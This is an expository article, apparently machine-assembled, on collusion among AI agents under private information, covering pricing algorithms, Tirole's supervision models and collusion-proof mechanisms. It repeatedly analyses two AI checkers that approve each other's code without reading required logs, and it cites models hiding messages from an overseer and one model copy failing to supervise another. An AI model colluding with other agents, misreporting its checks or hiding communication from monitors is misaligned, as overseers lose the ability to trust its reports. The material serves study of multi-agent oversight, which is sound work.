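# Collusion between AI agents under information asymmetry: theory, experiments and field evidence

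## What collusion and private information mean here

AI agents collude when they act together in a way that benefits them at the expense of the person or firm they work for, a rival, or the other side of a market. The agents may be pricing programs, trading programs or language models that carry out tasks for a company. Economists have had a theory of collusion among firms since the 1960s. Researchers now study when software behaves the same way, and how this changes when the agents know things that others do not.

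Suppose a company runs two AI agents that write software, and its rules require each agent to read the complete log of the other's tests and approve the code before it goes live. Reading the logs is slow, and a rejection delays both agents. After a few weeks, each approves the other's work without reading the log. The company sees the same approvals it would see if both agents had done their checks, and only the two agents have the information that they did not. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a laboratory version of this, in which pairs of language models accepted each other's work without the log the rule required.

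The company in this example is the principal, the person or firm that an agent acts for. A principal usually knows less than its agent does, which is often why it delegated the task. Here the principal is also the victim, but in other cases the victim is someone else. When the pricing programs of two shops both settle on a high price, the shops earn more and their customers pay for it. Each program has served its principal well, so an agent's loyalty to its principal does not prevent this kind of collusion.

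Information asymmetry means that one party knows something relevant that another does not. That knowledge is the first party's private information. In the textbook example, from the economist George Akerlof in 1970, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not. A seller with a bad car would also call it good, so the buyer discounts the seller's claims, and a good car may go unsold even though both sides would gain from the sale.

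*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers both collusion and information asymmetry. It divides the failures of multi-agent systems into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people do not want them to. It also lists seven risk factors that make such failures more likely, including information asymmetry. It links information asymmetry mainly to miscoordination, deception and conflict, so the role of information asymmetry in collusion is less explored. One case study does combine the two. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others, language models passed hidden messages while an overseer monitored them, and they succeeded more often when they shared background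 knowledge that the overseer lacked.

Hammond and colleagues also note that there is no generally accepted definition of collusion, and that AI makes the usual definitions harder to apply. Most classic examples involve secrecy and a broken law or rule, but it is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program, and existing law may not cover what it does. AI may also blur the usual line between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which each only responds to what the others do. Programs can exchange signals that people do not recognise as messages, and they can act in step without exchanging anything because of a common cause, such as shared training. Tacit collusion is the main concern for pricing software, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) treats algorithmic collusion as a form of it.

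### Who is in the dark

The effect of private information on collusion depends on who lacks it.

Agents that know more than their principal can hide collusion more easily. The company with the two checkers relies on their reports, so it may not suspect anything when the reports agree. It could buy an independent check or pay an agent for exposing its partner, but both cost money, and the agents can respond with a side contract, a hidden agreement about what they will report and how they will share the gain. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe face the same problem because they use one AI system to oversee or challenge another. Hammond and colleagues point out that these proposals rely on the systems not cooperating.

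Colluders may instead know more than a rival or a trading partner, and their profit then comes from that knowledge. Two car dealers who both know which of their cars are sound can each keep quiet about the bad ones. If one offered independent inspections, it would take customers from the other, so silence is profitable only as long as both keep to it. Two informed traders in a financial market are in a similar position. If one buys heavily on good news, the price rises and reveals the news to others, so both earn more if both hold back.

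When the colluders know different things from each other, collusion tends to be harder. Two dealers who both intend to keep prices high cannot be sure the other is doing so if each can give discounts in private. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, makes this point about personalised pricing. A rival that collects prices from a firm's website does not necessarily see what an individual customer pays, so it cannot easily tell whether the firm is undercutting. Dividing the gain is also harder. An agent that does not know its partner's costs or alternatives has to weigh a larger share against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both agents ask for too much and the deal fails.

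A single setting can contain several of these information gaps. The two checkers keep information from the company, but each may also be unsure whether the other really skipped the log. More private information can therefore make collusion easier or harder, and a study of one gap is weak evidence about another.

### Why colluders keep to a bargain that no court enforces

Colluders usually have a reason to cheat one another. A repeated game shows what can hold them back.

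Two sellers compete repeatedly, with no known last period. In each period, each seller charges a high price or a low one. Each earns P if both charge the high price and N if both charge the low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns D and the other earns less than N. D is larger than P, which is larger than N. In a single period, a seller earns more by charging the low price whatever the other does, so both charging the low price is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Most studies use this equilibrium as the competitive benchmark.

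Repetition matters because a seller can respond tomorrow to what its rival did today. The simplest such response is the grim trigger strategy: charge the high price as long as both sellers have always done so, and after any cut charge the low price for ever. Whether that threat is enough depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent values the next period relative to this one. Colluding for ever is worth

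P + δP + δ²P + … = P/(1 − δ).

Cheating now brings D once and N in every later period, which is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Colluding is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − P)/(D − N).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating once, and the bottom is that gain plus P − N, the loss in each period of punishment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for two sellers who can see each other's prices. Both sellers must meet it, so collusion can last only if the less patient one does.

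With D = 12, P = 10 and N = 6, the threshold is (12 − 10)/(12 − 6) = 1/3. A seller with a discount factor of exactly 1/3 is indifferent, since colluding and cheating are both worth 15. At 1/2, colluding is worth 20 and cheating 18. At 1/5, colluding is worth 12.5 and cheating 13.5, so collusion breaks down. If the sellers aim for a higher price, at which P is 11 and D is 15, they need a discount factor of at least 4/9. Keppo and colleagues prove more generally that a higher collusive price takes more patience to sustain.

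The threat also has to be believable. It is believable under grim trigger because once one seller permanently charges the low price, the other can do no better than charge it too. Harrington compares such an arrangement to a self-enforcing contract, in which the firms penalize each other and each finds it worthwhile to carry out the penalty.

This condition assumes that each seller sees a price cut as soon as it happens. A seller who can hide a cut has less reason to fear punishment. The condition also shows only when collusion can last and does not explain how it begins. Charging the low price forever is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, and the inequality gives sellers with no shared history no reason to start at the high price.

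Most of the evidence on AI agents concerns Q-learners and language-model agents. A Q-learner is a program that learns by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and usually choosing the action with the highest estimate. A language-model agent is a general text model that receives written instructions and a written record of past events, then replies with its next action. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), firms are adopting language-model agents for pricing because they are cheaper and more accessible than other models. The discount factor can be set for both kinds of agent. It is a parameter in a Q-learner's formula, and Keppo and colleagues wrote it into their language models' prompts.

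### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about whether an outcome worse than competition is enough to count as collusion. Harrington thinks it is not, and says that firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. High prices can have other causes. For example, if firms persuaded a government to impose a price floor, customers would pay more even though no firm was punishing another. Under this enforcement-based definition, the sellers' high price is collusive because they sustain it with the grim trigger.

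Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, instead define collusion by its outcome. Following Abada and co-authors, they count as algorithmic collusion any persistent outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. The argument for this definition is that a high price does harm whatever rule produced it. Keppo and colleagues agree, and add that nobody can verify how human executives arrive at a high price either. Their own test requires prices to stabilize above the one-period Nash equilibrium.

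The two definitions classify some real algorithms differently. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) study Q-learners that start with an estimate of zero for every price and revise the estimate for a price only after charging it. If all the firms charge the high price throughout their experimental phase, its estimate becomes positive while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero. When experimentation ends, each firm charges the high price permanently because it never learned that undercutting is more profitable, and no punishment is involved. Other researchers call this spurious collusion and reserve "genuine" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Chica and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on the probability of this lock-in, which does not show that it is common, and the same mechanism can also lock in the competitive price. Researchers can distinguish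 spurious from genuine collusion by forcing one agent to cut its price and checking whether the other retaliates.

Two models show that competent sellers can arrive at high prices without threats. This contradicts the argument, made by economists who insist on enforcement, that without a threat a high price means some firm is failing to maximise its profit, which a competent firm would correct. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), one seller uses a standard no-regret learning algorithm, which over time does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed probability distribution that puts a lot of weight on very high prices. It ignores its rival completely, so it cannot threaten it. Even so, the learner raises its prices over time, prices come close to the monopoly level, and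 both sellers share in the profit. For some algorithms of this kind, neither seller could gain by switching to another. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) reaches a similar result with two firms that care nothing for future profits, so no punishment could deter them. Both models have only two sellers, and they leave open how often real markets work this way.

The definition of collusion affects the choice of remedy. American law forbids agreements to fix prices, and courts look for evidence that competitors communicated. Harrington concludes that programs which collude through their prices alone would probably break no American law, and proposes a ban on pricing algorithms that reward and punish. Such a ban is impractical for human managers, whose strategies are in their heads, but an investigator can test a program by feeding it different rival prices and recording how it responds.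 However, this test would clear the Q-learners that never tried undercutting and the seller that ignores its rival. More experimentation may be a better remedy for the Q-learners, because Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada and others in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

A regulator that judges by outcomes would catch all of these cases, but to call a price too high it needs to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that the firms know better than it does. It may also punish a firm that merely priced badly. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that without a threat or an agreement to point to, a regulator finds it very hard to object to prices.

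Some proposals for regulating pricing algorithms do not depend on finding threats. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two co-authors propose a statistical audit of an algorithm's own data, to check whether it could have earned more by consistently replacing one price with another, a shortfall known as regret. If every seller passes, prices end up competitive. Hartline would ban the algorithms that fail, including the seller that ignores its rival, though he does not consider that seller's behavior collusion, since "collusion is a two-way thing". Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result on collusion without threats, doubts that the law can go so far. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he told Quanta Magazine, and that has not been illegal. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria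 and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) instead proposes regulating the information that algorithms receive. Regulators should allow what a seller needs to set its own price well, it argues, and restrict what predictably helps sellers coordinate.

The same question applies to the two checkers, because the same column of approvals could have two causes. Each may skip the log because reading it is tedious and nobody notices, in which case the company can deal with each agent separately, through spot checks or better pay for careful work. Or each may approve because a rejection would bring a rejection in return. The company would then do better to change the pairings often, so that an agent does not depend on the goodwill of the one it is checking.

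## Theory: when an informed supervisor sides with the agent it checks

A principal that cannot watch an agent can hire a supervisor to do it. Early economic models of supervision assumed that the supervisor was honest. Jean Tirole (1985) dropped that assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. He studied what happens when the supervisor and the agent can make a side contract at the principal's expense.

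The model has three tiers. The agent at the bottom does the work, and the principal at the top cannot see how hard it tries. The supervisor in the middle produces nothing, but learns something about the agent's effort and reports it to the principal. Tirole's examples include a foreman who supervises a worker for a manager, and a defense department that supervises a contractor for a government. The two AI checkers described earlier also fit, except that each is both supervisor and agent.

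### The engineer and the faulty pieces

In Tirole's main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal can confirm that the pieces arrived but cannot base pay on their true quality, perhaps because faults show up too late. A production engineer therefore tests a sample of fixed size and reports the number of faults, but can understate it.

Suppose first that the principal can see every payment. It pays the engineer the same wage regardless of the report, so the engineer gains nothing by lying and reports honestly. The principal can then cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. For one wage, the principal is as well informed as if it had tested the sample itself.

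Now suppose the worker and the engineer can make payments to each other that the principal cannot see. The flat wage fails, because the worker will pay the engineer to report fewer faults. Tirole shows that no other wage works either. The pair can divide the money as they like, so only the total the principal pays them matters. Say, with invented numbers, that the total is 100 for a clean report and 80 for a report of five faults. The pair will always report a clean sample and collect 100, so the worker has no reason to take care. If the principal instead pays more when the engineer reports faults, the pair gains by producing faulty pieces. The principal can do no better than pay the same total for every report, but then the worker makes the least possible effort and the engineer's wage is wasted.

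This is an extreme case, because the principal sees only delivery. If it also sees a rough sign of quality, such as customer complaints, it can tie the engineer's pay to that sign and give the engineer a reason to press the worker. A supervisor who does not mind risk could instead pay the principal a fixed sum and keep whatever the work earns. The supervisor and worker could not then cheat the principal, because its income would not depend on the work. Tirole thinks most supervisors are too averse to risk for that arrangement.

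Hidden rewards are rarely money, because a principal that discovers a bribe can use it as evidence. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and gave poor information about their workshops, and got calmer workshops in return. Defense contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Repeated dealing usually sustains such bargains, as it does among colluding sellers, though custom or a sense of honor can be enough in a short relationship.

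### What the principal must pay for evidence

The engineer is useless partly because the engineer receives the full value of what the worker pays. In practice, the person who receives a favor often gains less than the giver loses. Tirole allowed for this loss in a 1992 version of the model, which *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) restates compactly. In this version, the supervisor's evidence is hard information, meaning the supervisor can hide it but not forge it.

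In an invented example, a supplier (the agent) can make one unit of a product worth 50 to the principal. The unit costs the supplier either 20 or 30, with equal probability, and only the supplier knows which. An offer of 20 would attract only a low-cost supplier and give the principal an expected gain of 15. An offer of 30 attracts both kinds and gives a gain of 20, so the principal offers 30. A low-cost supplier then keeps 10 as an information rent, an extra payment it gets because only it knows its cost.

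A supervisor can find proof of a low cost in 80% of the cases where the cost is in fact low. With that proof the principal would pay only 20, so the supplier would give up to 10 to have the proof hidden. Call this stake Δ, and let k be the share of any transfer that arrives. The most the supervisor can receive for hiding the proof is kΔ, so it will produce the proof if the principal's reward R satisfies

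R ≥ kΔ.

If 60% of a transfer arrives, the reward must be at least 0.6 × 10 = 6. A reward of 5 would fail because the supplier could hand over 9, of which 5.4 would arrive, and still keep 1. At a reward of 6, the supplier would have to hand over the full 10 and gain nothing. The arrangement is then collusion-proof, meaning no side contract available to the two makes them better off.

The evidence is worth buying only if it saves more than it costs. Proof turns up with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and it saves the principal 10 each time. An honest supervisor who needed no reward would therefore lower the expected payment from 30 to 26. The rewards cost 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average, which brings the total back up to 28.4. If p is the probability of proof, the principal's net saving is

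p(1 − k)Δ = 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6.

A supervisor who also wanted a basic wage above 1.6 would not be worth hiring. The saving disappears when k is 1, because the principal must then pay as much for the proof as it saves.

The principal can also reduce what the agent gains from collusion. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains that in the 1986 model, where the agent chooses how hard to work, the principal weakens the agent's incentives so that there is less rent to protect. The agent then works less. Transfers lose no value in that model, but the supervisor dislikes risk, so the principal has to pay extra when the reward depends on evidence turning up.

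The reward condition assumes that the supervisor has looked for evidence. But an agent may pay the supervisor not to look, which *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) calls ex ante collusion. This is closer to what the two checkers do when they approve work without opening the log, because neither has any evidence to hide. The principal can prevent ex ante collusion by widening the gap between the pay for a report with evidence and the pay for an empty one. The principal can ignore the problem if supervision costs little and is likely to find evidence.

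Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) finds that collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs when the supervisor monitors the agent's effort, again with evidence that the supervisor can hide but not forge. The reason may be that the principal rarely has to pay the reward. If it promises 6 for proof of shirking, the supervisor cannot be bought, so the agent works and there is no shirking to prove. But a reward cannot deter an agent from having a low cost, so the supervisor keeps finding proof of it and the principal keeps paying. Kessler concludes that a principal does better to monitor what an agent does than to audit what it privately knows. Kessler's *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* adds that the frequency of monitoring does not matter in this case, provided that the monitoring is accurate enough.

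### When the supervisor can invent its report

Soft information is information that the supervisor can freely misreport. A reward of 6 for reporting a low cost then creates a new problem, because the supervisor can invent a report to collect the reward.

Baliga's solution, which assumes that the supplier knows what the supervisor has found, is to question the two separately. If both report a low cost, the principal pays the supplier 20 and the supervisor 6. If both report that the supervisor found nothing, the supplier gets 30 and the supervisor gets nothing. If the reports differ, the principal pays neither. The supplier could hide a low cost only by giving up its whole gain of 10 to make up for the 6 the supervisor would lose. The supervisor could invent a low cost only if the supplier agreed, but the supplier would lose 10 and the supervisor has only 6 to offer. The expected cost is again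 28.4, so soft information is as useful here as hard information.

However, Baliga proves only that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the same payments also allow a dishonest one. Suppose the supervisor has found a low cost but expects the supplier to report that the supervisor found nothing. The supervisor gets zero whether it agrees or disagrees, so it loses nothing by agreeing. The supplier then keeps its 10 without paying a bribe.

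Baliga's supervisor is useful only if side payments lose some of their value when they are transferred. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, assumed instead that side payments arrive in full and that the colluders always keep their bargain. They found that soft information is still useful as long as the colluders don't share all their information with each other. In their model, the supervisor sees a signal of the agent's cost but not the cost itself, while the agent knows both.

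An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. A contractor's cost per unit is either low or high, and the difference is 1. A low-cost contractor can pose as a high-cost one and earn a rent of 1 on every unit the principal orders from high-cost contractors. To limit this rent, the principal orders 4 units from a high-cost contractor when the supervisor reports a sign of low cost, and 10 units otherwise. A low-cost contractor therefore earns a rent of 4 if the supervisor reports the sign and 10 if not, so hiding the sign is worth 6 to the contractor.

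Suppose that three in four contractors who show this sign have low costs. The principal pays the supervisor 6 if the contractor then admits to a low cost, and fines it 18 if the contractor reports a high one. The payment and the fine average out to zero, and the 6 is enough to match the bribe. To avoid the fine, the supervisor would like to hide the sign whenever the contractor's cost is high, but it has to offer the side contract before it knows the cost. If the side contract raises the high-cost contractor's order from 4 units to 10, a low-cost contractor will want a rent of 10 instead of 4 to admit its low cost. The supervisor then avoids a fine of 18 a quarter of the time and pays 6 more in rent three quarters of the time. Both average 4.5, so it gains nothing.

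A supervisor who knew the contractor's exact cost would not face this trade-off. The supervisor and contractor would act as a single party, and the supervisor would be no use to the principal. A sign that carries no information is useless too, so the principal does best with a supervisor who knows a good deal about the agent but not everything. A cautious supervisor also wants extra pay to accept a gamble between 6 and −18. The principal can make the gamble smaller by bringing the two order sizes closer together, but then makes less use of the sign.

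Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that the principal loses nothing by letting the supervisor hire the agent, a result they call the Equivalence Principle. If the principal deals with the agent directly, it gains only the power to set what the agent gets for refusing a side contract. Raising that amount does not help, because the supervisor would have to offer a low-cost agent more in any case and so would have less reason to hold down the agent's rent. The principal relies on that conflict between them. It therefore wants the amount to be as low as possible, and when the supervisor hires the agent, the amount is zero.

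Later work limits this result. Asseyer (2020) points out that the case for delegation depends on exactly what the supervisor knows about the agent. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020), in *Consulting collusive experts*, let the expert and the agent also coordinate on whether to take part. In their model, the principal never benefits from putting the expert in charge of the agent's contract, but usually benefits from asking for the expert's opinion.

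### What Tirole concluded about organizations

Tirole points out that long relationships help a supervisor and an agent to enforce their bargain. Economists had mostly seen such relationships as an advantage, because a principal learns more about an agent over time. Tirole's point could explain why large organizations move supervisors between jobs, and why they pay for outside consultants who know less about the business but owe nobody a favor. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper, applies the idea to AI by proposing to rotate model versions, partners and overseers.

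A long relationship between the supervisor and the principal could discourage collusion, but Tirole expects the agent to have the advantage in winning the supervisor's cooperation. The agent knows how hard it worked, so it can tell whether the supervisor has kept to their bargain, while the principal has little way of telling whether a good report is honest.

Strong incentives are risky for a similar reason. A large bonus for good results gives the agent more to gain from a false report, and so more to offer the supervisor. Tirole suggests that this is why supervisors often control only how a fixed reward is divided among agents, as with promotions. The supervisor then can't favor everyone at once, although it can still collude with a few favorites.

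Finally, a principal that cannot trust reports from its subordinates tends to govern by impersonal rules. A foreman may have no power to excuse an absent worker, even when only the foreman knows that the worker had a good reason. Compliance with such a rule is easy to check, but the rule wastes what the foreman knows.

Tirole offers these patterns as indirect evidence for the theory, but the evidence is weak because each pattern has other explanations. People also change jobs to escape monotony or to learn, and rules can protect workers from their supervisors.

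### One AI model checking another

Tirole wrote about people, so his model applies to AI systems only by inference. Its division of knowledge fits them well, as the two checkers show. An approval is soft information, since a model can issue one without reading anything, while a failing test that the company can rerun is closer to hard information. This suggests rewarding checkers for reproducible faults rather than for rejections, which they could invent.

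The theory of soft information also suggests a problem with using one copy of a model to supervise another. If both copies have the same log and can predict each other well, neither has much information that the other lacks. The supervising copy would then resemble the perfectly informed supervisor, who is no use to the principal. This holds only if the copies can also make and keep a side agreement, which the theory assumes.

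The form of the hidden transfer is less clear. The obvious candidate is an approval in return, similar to the favors that Tirole describes. The giver loses almost nothing by it and the receiver may gain a lot, so k could be close to 1 or above, and the reward needed to prevent collusion could exceed what the evidence saves. Other candidates appear in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles and sure amounts. Its prompts tie the model's winnings to extra computing power, to making future responses more helpful, or to money for a human recipient. The researchers chose these as things that models might want, which does not show that models do want them.

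A checker may also be lenient without a bribe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites work by Panickssery and others in which a language model recognized its own outputs and scored them above those of other models. The reward condition does not cover this bias because it sets the reward by the size of the bribe.

The theory also assumes that the supervisor values the reward. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal has to understand what motivates an AI agent or assume that it responds to the same incentives as people. Available experiments give that assumption little support. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and found that each model's choices were consistent. They then gave the models writing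 tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text was the best. Blind judges preferred the text written for a favored outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Text written under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better work when told to.

Promises of money did no better in *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), which offered 23 models payment for each correct answer on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort and found no detectable effect. On four of the tasks, though, average accuracy was at least 90% without any promise, which left little room for improvement. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports that two models did not overstate their results on short tasks with an outside check, although a simple theory of incentives might predict that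 they would.

These experiments measure the quality of work, while a colluding supervisor chooses what to report. The difference may matter, because Zhou and Ackerman's models did have consistent preferences when they only had to choose. A checker instructed to maximize a score may therefore respond to a reward of 6 much as the theory predicts, while one without such instructions may ignore the reward.

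Training may match the theory more closely than a promise in a prompt does, because reinforcing reports that score well changes what a model does whether or not it values anything. Training could also supply the bribe. If developers score two checkers on how quickly their shared project ships, each approval raises both scores, and a reward for finding faults would have to outweigh that gain.

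## Theory: when agents with private information collude against the rules set for them

A principal without a supervisor can ask the agents themselves what they know. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make them answer honestly. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' reports into a decision and payments, as an auction turns bids into a winner and a price. The central result, the revelation principle, is that if a principal can achieve an outcome with some mechanism, it can also achieve it with one that asks each agent for its private information and makes honesty the agent's best choice.

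*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) gives the example of a buyer who needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the supplier knows it. The buyer holds a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder wins and is paid the higher bid. A supplier can do no better than bid its cost, because a higher bid would not raise its payment and could lose it a profitable job. The buyer therefore pays the higher of the two costs, which averages 2/3. No other mechanism costs the buyer less if the suppliers act separately.

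Under the revelation principle, a mechanism only has to ensure that no agent gains by lying while the others are honest, so it can still reward agents who lie together. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, point out that applying the principle to a group means assuming that the agents cannot enforce agreements with each other, or that the principal can prevent such agreements at no cost.

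### How a bidding ring works

The two suppliers can defeat the second-price auction by first holding a private "knockout" auction, in which each bids what it would pay the other to step aside. The higher bidder pays its bid to the other, who then bids 1 in the official auction, so the winner of the knockout gets the job at a price of 1. Che and Kim calculate that a supplier with cost c bids (1 − c)/3 in the knockout. The supplier with the lower cost therefore always wins it, which makes the suppliers' joint profit as high as possible.

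The buyer now pays 1 instead of an average of 2/3. Each supplier expects to gain half the difference, or 1/6, whatever its own cost. Preston McAfee and John McMillan analyzed such rings in 1992. They distinguished strong cartels, whose members can pay each other, from weak cartels, whose members cannot.

A seller has the same problem when buyers form a cartel. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) summarizes earlier work showing that in standard auctions a strong cartel never pays more than the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. Raising the reserve price reduces the seller's loss but doesn't stop the collusion.

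*Efficient Collusion in Optimal Auctions* (Dequiedt, 2006) cites two studies of real bidding rings. In one, collusion at US Forest Service timber sales cost the seller an estimated 7.9% of what it would have earned from competing bidders. In the other, firms bidding for school milk contracts in Florida and Texas colluded almost as well as if they had been a single firm. Both studies concern ordinary auction formats, so they do not test the mechanisms economists have since designed to resist collusion.

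### The side contract as a game

Laffont and Martimort made the side contract part of the principal's problem. Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2000, describe this sequence:

1. Each agent learns its private information.
2. The principal announces a mechanism. If either agent refuses to take part, there is no deal.
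3. A third party, who knows neither agent's information, offers them a side contract.
4. Each agent accepts or refuses the side contract. If both accept, they report their information to the third party, who tells them what to report to the principal. If either refuses, they act separately.
5. The principal carries out the decision and the payments, and the third party enforces the side payments.

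The third party wants the two agents to earn as much as possible in total, but has no money of its own. It need not be a real person. Laffont and Martimort use it as shorthand for whatever repeated dealings hold a real coalition together, and regard the result as the most that collusion could achieve. *Collusion enforcement* (2022) notes that work on auctions has often set enforcement aside similarly, by assuming that a cartel can control its members' bids and enforce their payments.

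Quesada (2004), in *Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem*, objects that assuming a neutral organizer makes the coalition look more efficient than it is. In Quesada's model, one of the agents proposes the side contract and tries to profit from it at the other's expense.

The main insight of this work is that the third party, like the principal, has to get the agents to reveal their private information. Suppose a ring of suppliers paid its members to step aside, and paid more to those with low costs because they give up more profit. A supplier with a high cost would then claim a low one. To get honest reports, the ring has to pay information rents out of the gains from collusion. A principal can design a mechanism that makes those gains too small to cover the rents.

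### When one agent's information says something about another's

Laffont and Martimort (1997) studied two firms with uncorrelated private information, meaning that knowing one firm's cost does not help predict the other's. They found that a principal who may set different terms for the two firms can prevent collusion and still earn as much as it would if the firms could not make side contracts.

Correlated information changes this. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that correlation helps the principal when agents don't collude, because the principal can check one agent's report against another's. Suppose the earlier supplier, whose cost is either 20 or 30, is joined by a second supplier with the same possible costs that makes another part. Both use the same raw material, so their costs match three times out of four. The principal pays 20 to a supplier that reports a low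 cost. It pays a supplier that reports a high cost 35 if the other also reports a high cost, and 15 if the other reports a low one.

An honest high-cost supplier breaks even, because 0.75 × 5 = 0.25 × 15. A low-cost supplier that poses as a high-cost one gains 10 from the higher price, but its partner probably has a low cost too and will report it. The expected adjustment is

0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 15 = −10,

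which cancels the gain. The principal therefore gets the truth without paying any information rent.

If two low-cost suppliers collude, however, both can report high costs, and each then receives 35 for a part that costs it 20. Weaker correlation between costs makes the problem worse because the principal has to use larger adjustments. If the costs match only 51% of the time, the adjustments must be plus 245 and minus 255, and each colluder makes a profit of 255.

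Laffont and Martimort found that with two agents and positively correlated information, the principal cannot avoid some loss from collusion. In their example, a government taxes two people to fund a public project, and each person may place a high or low value on it. To stop them from jointly understating their values, the government has to leave some rent to those with high values and build a smaller project when either reports a low value. When the correlation is weak, not knowing each other's values barely hampers their collusion.

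Reselling can add to the loss. In Meng and Tian (2014), *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments*, a seller whose two buyers can also pass goods to each other has to distort the quantities it offers even further.

Che and Kim showed in 2006 that the loss usually disappears when there are more than two agents, because the principal has more payments to work with. With two agents and two possible costs each, a mechanism specifies 8 payments, which would have to satisfy 12 conditions. Adding a third agent with three possible costs raises the number of payments to 36 but the number of conditions to only 29. The principal can then have the agents bet against each other, so that no joint lie changes the principal's total payment for a given outcome. The result covers almost all patterns of correlation, although with exactly three agents at least one must have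 more than two possible costs.

### Selling the job to the ring

Che and Kim's method gives the principal a fixed gain and leaves everything else to the agents. In the procurement example, the two suppliers again bid for the job and the lower bidder does it. But the buyer now pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who pays the winner the amount of the winning bid. The loser is like a prime contractor that hires the winner as a subcontractor.

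In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.8, the bids are 0.567 and 0.767. The buyer pays 0.667 to the supplier with the higher cost, which passes on 0.567 and keeps 0.1. The other supplier does the job at a cost of 0.2 and earns 0.367. The outcomes for these two suppliers compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Buyer pays | Supplier with cost 0.2 earns | Supplier with cost 0.8 earns |
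|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no collusion | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Second-price auction with a ring | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Fixed payment of 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.100 |

In this example, the supplier with the lower cost earns less in the ring than in honest competition, but it joins before it knows its rival's cost, when it expects to earn 0.487 from the ring and 0.32 from competition. It also expects 0.32 under the fixed payment, so it is as willing to take part as in the ordinary auction.

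Under the fixed payment, the suppliers gain nothing by colluding. Together they always receive 2/3 and bear the cost of the job, so they can increase their combined profit only by having the cheaper supplier do it, which already happens. Che and Kim note that the buyer could get the same result by paying 2/3 to a consortium of the suppliers and letting it hold its own auction.

It is harder to see why the method works when the principal and the ring want different outcomes. In an example from Pavlov, a seller offers one good to two buyers, whose values for it are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller earns most, 5/12 on average, by keeping the good unless a buyer values it at 1/2 or more. If the seller instead charged the buyers a total of 5/12 in advance and let them bid against each other for the good, with the bids going to the rival, the buyers would always want the good to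 be sold.

They cannot afford to do so, because the ring has to pay its own members for honesty. If the buyer with the higher value always gets the good, it is worth 2/3 on average. After the fee, this leaves

2/3 − 5/12 = 1/4.

The information rents needed for that outcome average 1/3, so the ring would be 1/12 short. If the good goes unsold when both values are below 1/2, its average worth falls to 7/12, which leaves 1/6 after the fee, exactly enough to cover the rents for this outcome. The ring can therefore afford only the outcome the seller wanted, and the seller receives 5/12 in any case.

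Sometimes only some agents collude, such as local firms bidding against outsiders. The colluders may then take money from the honest agents instead of the principal. Che and Kim extend their mechanism to this case when private information is uncorrelated, provided the intended outcome also gives the honest agents a reason to take part and tell the truth whatever information the others have. The principal needs to identify only two of the colluders and can make them bear the risk.

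### What the result depends on

These are proofs, so their practical value depends on their assumptions.

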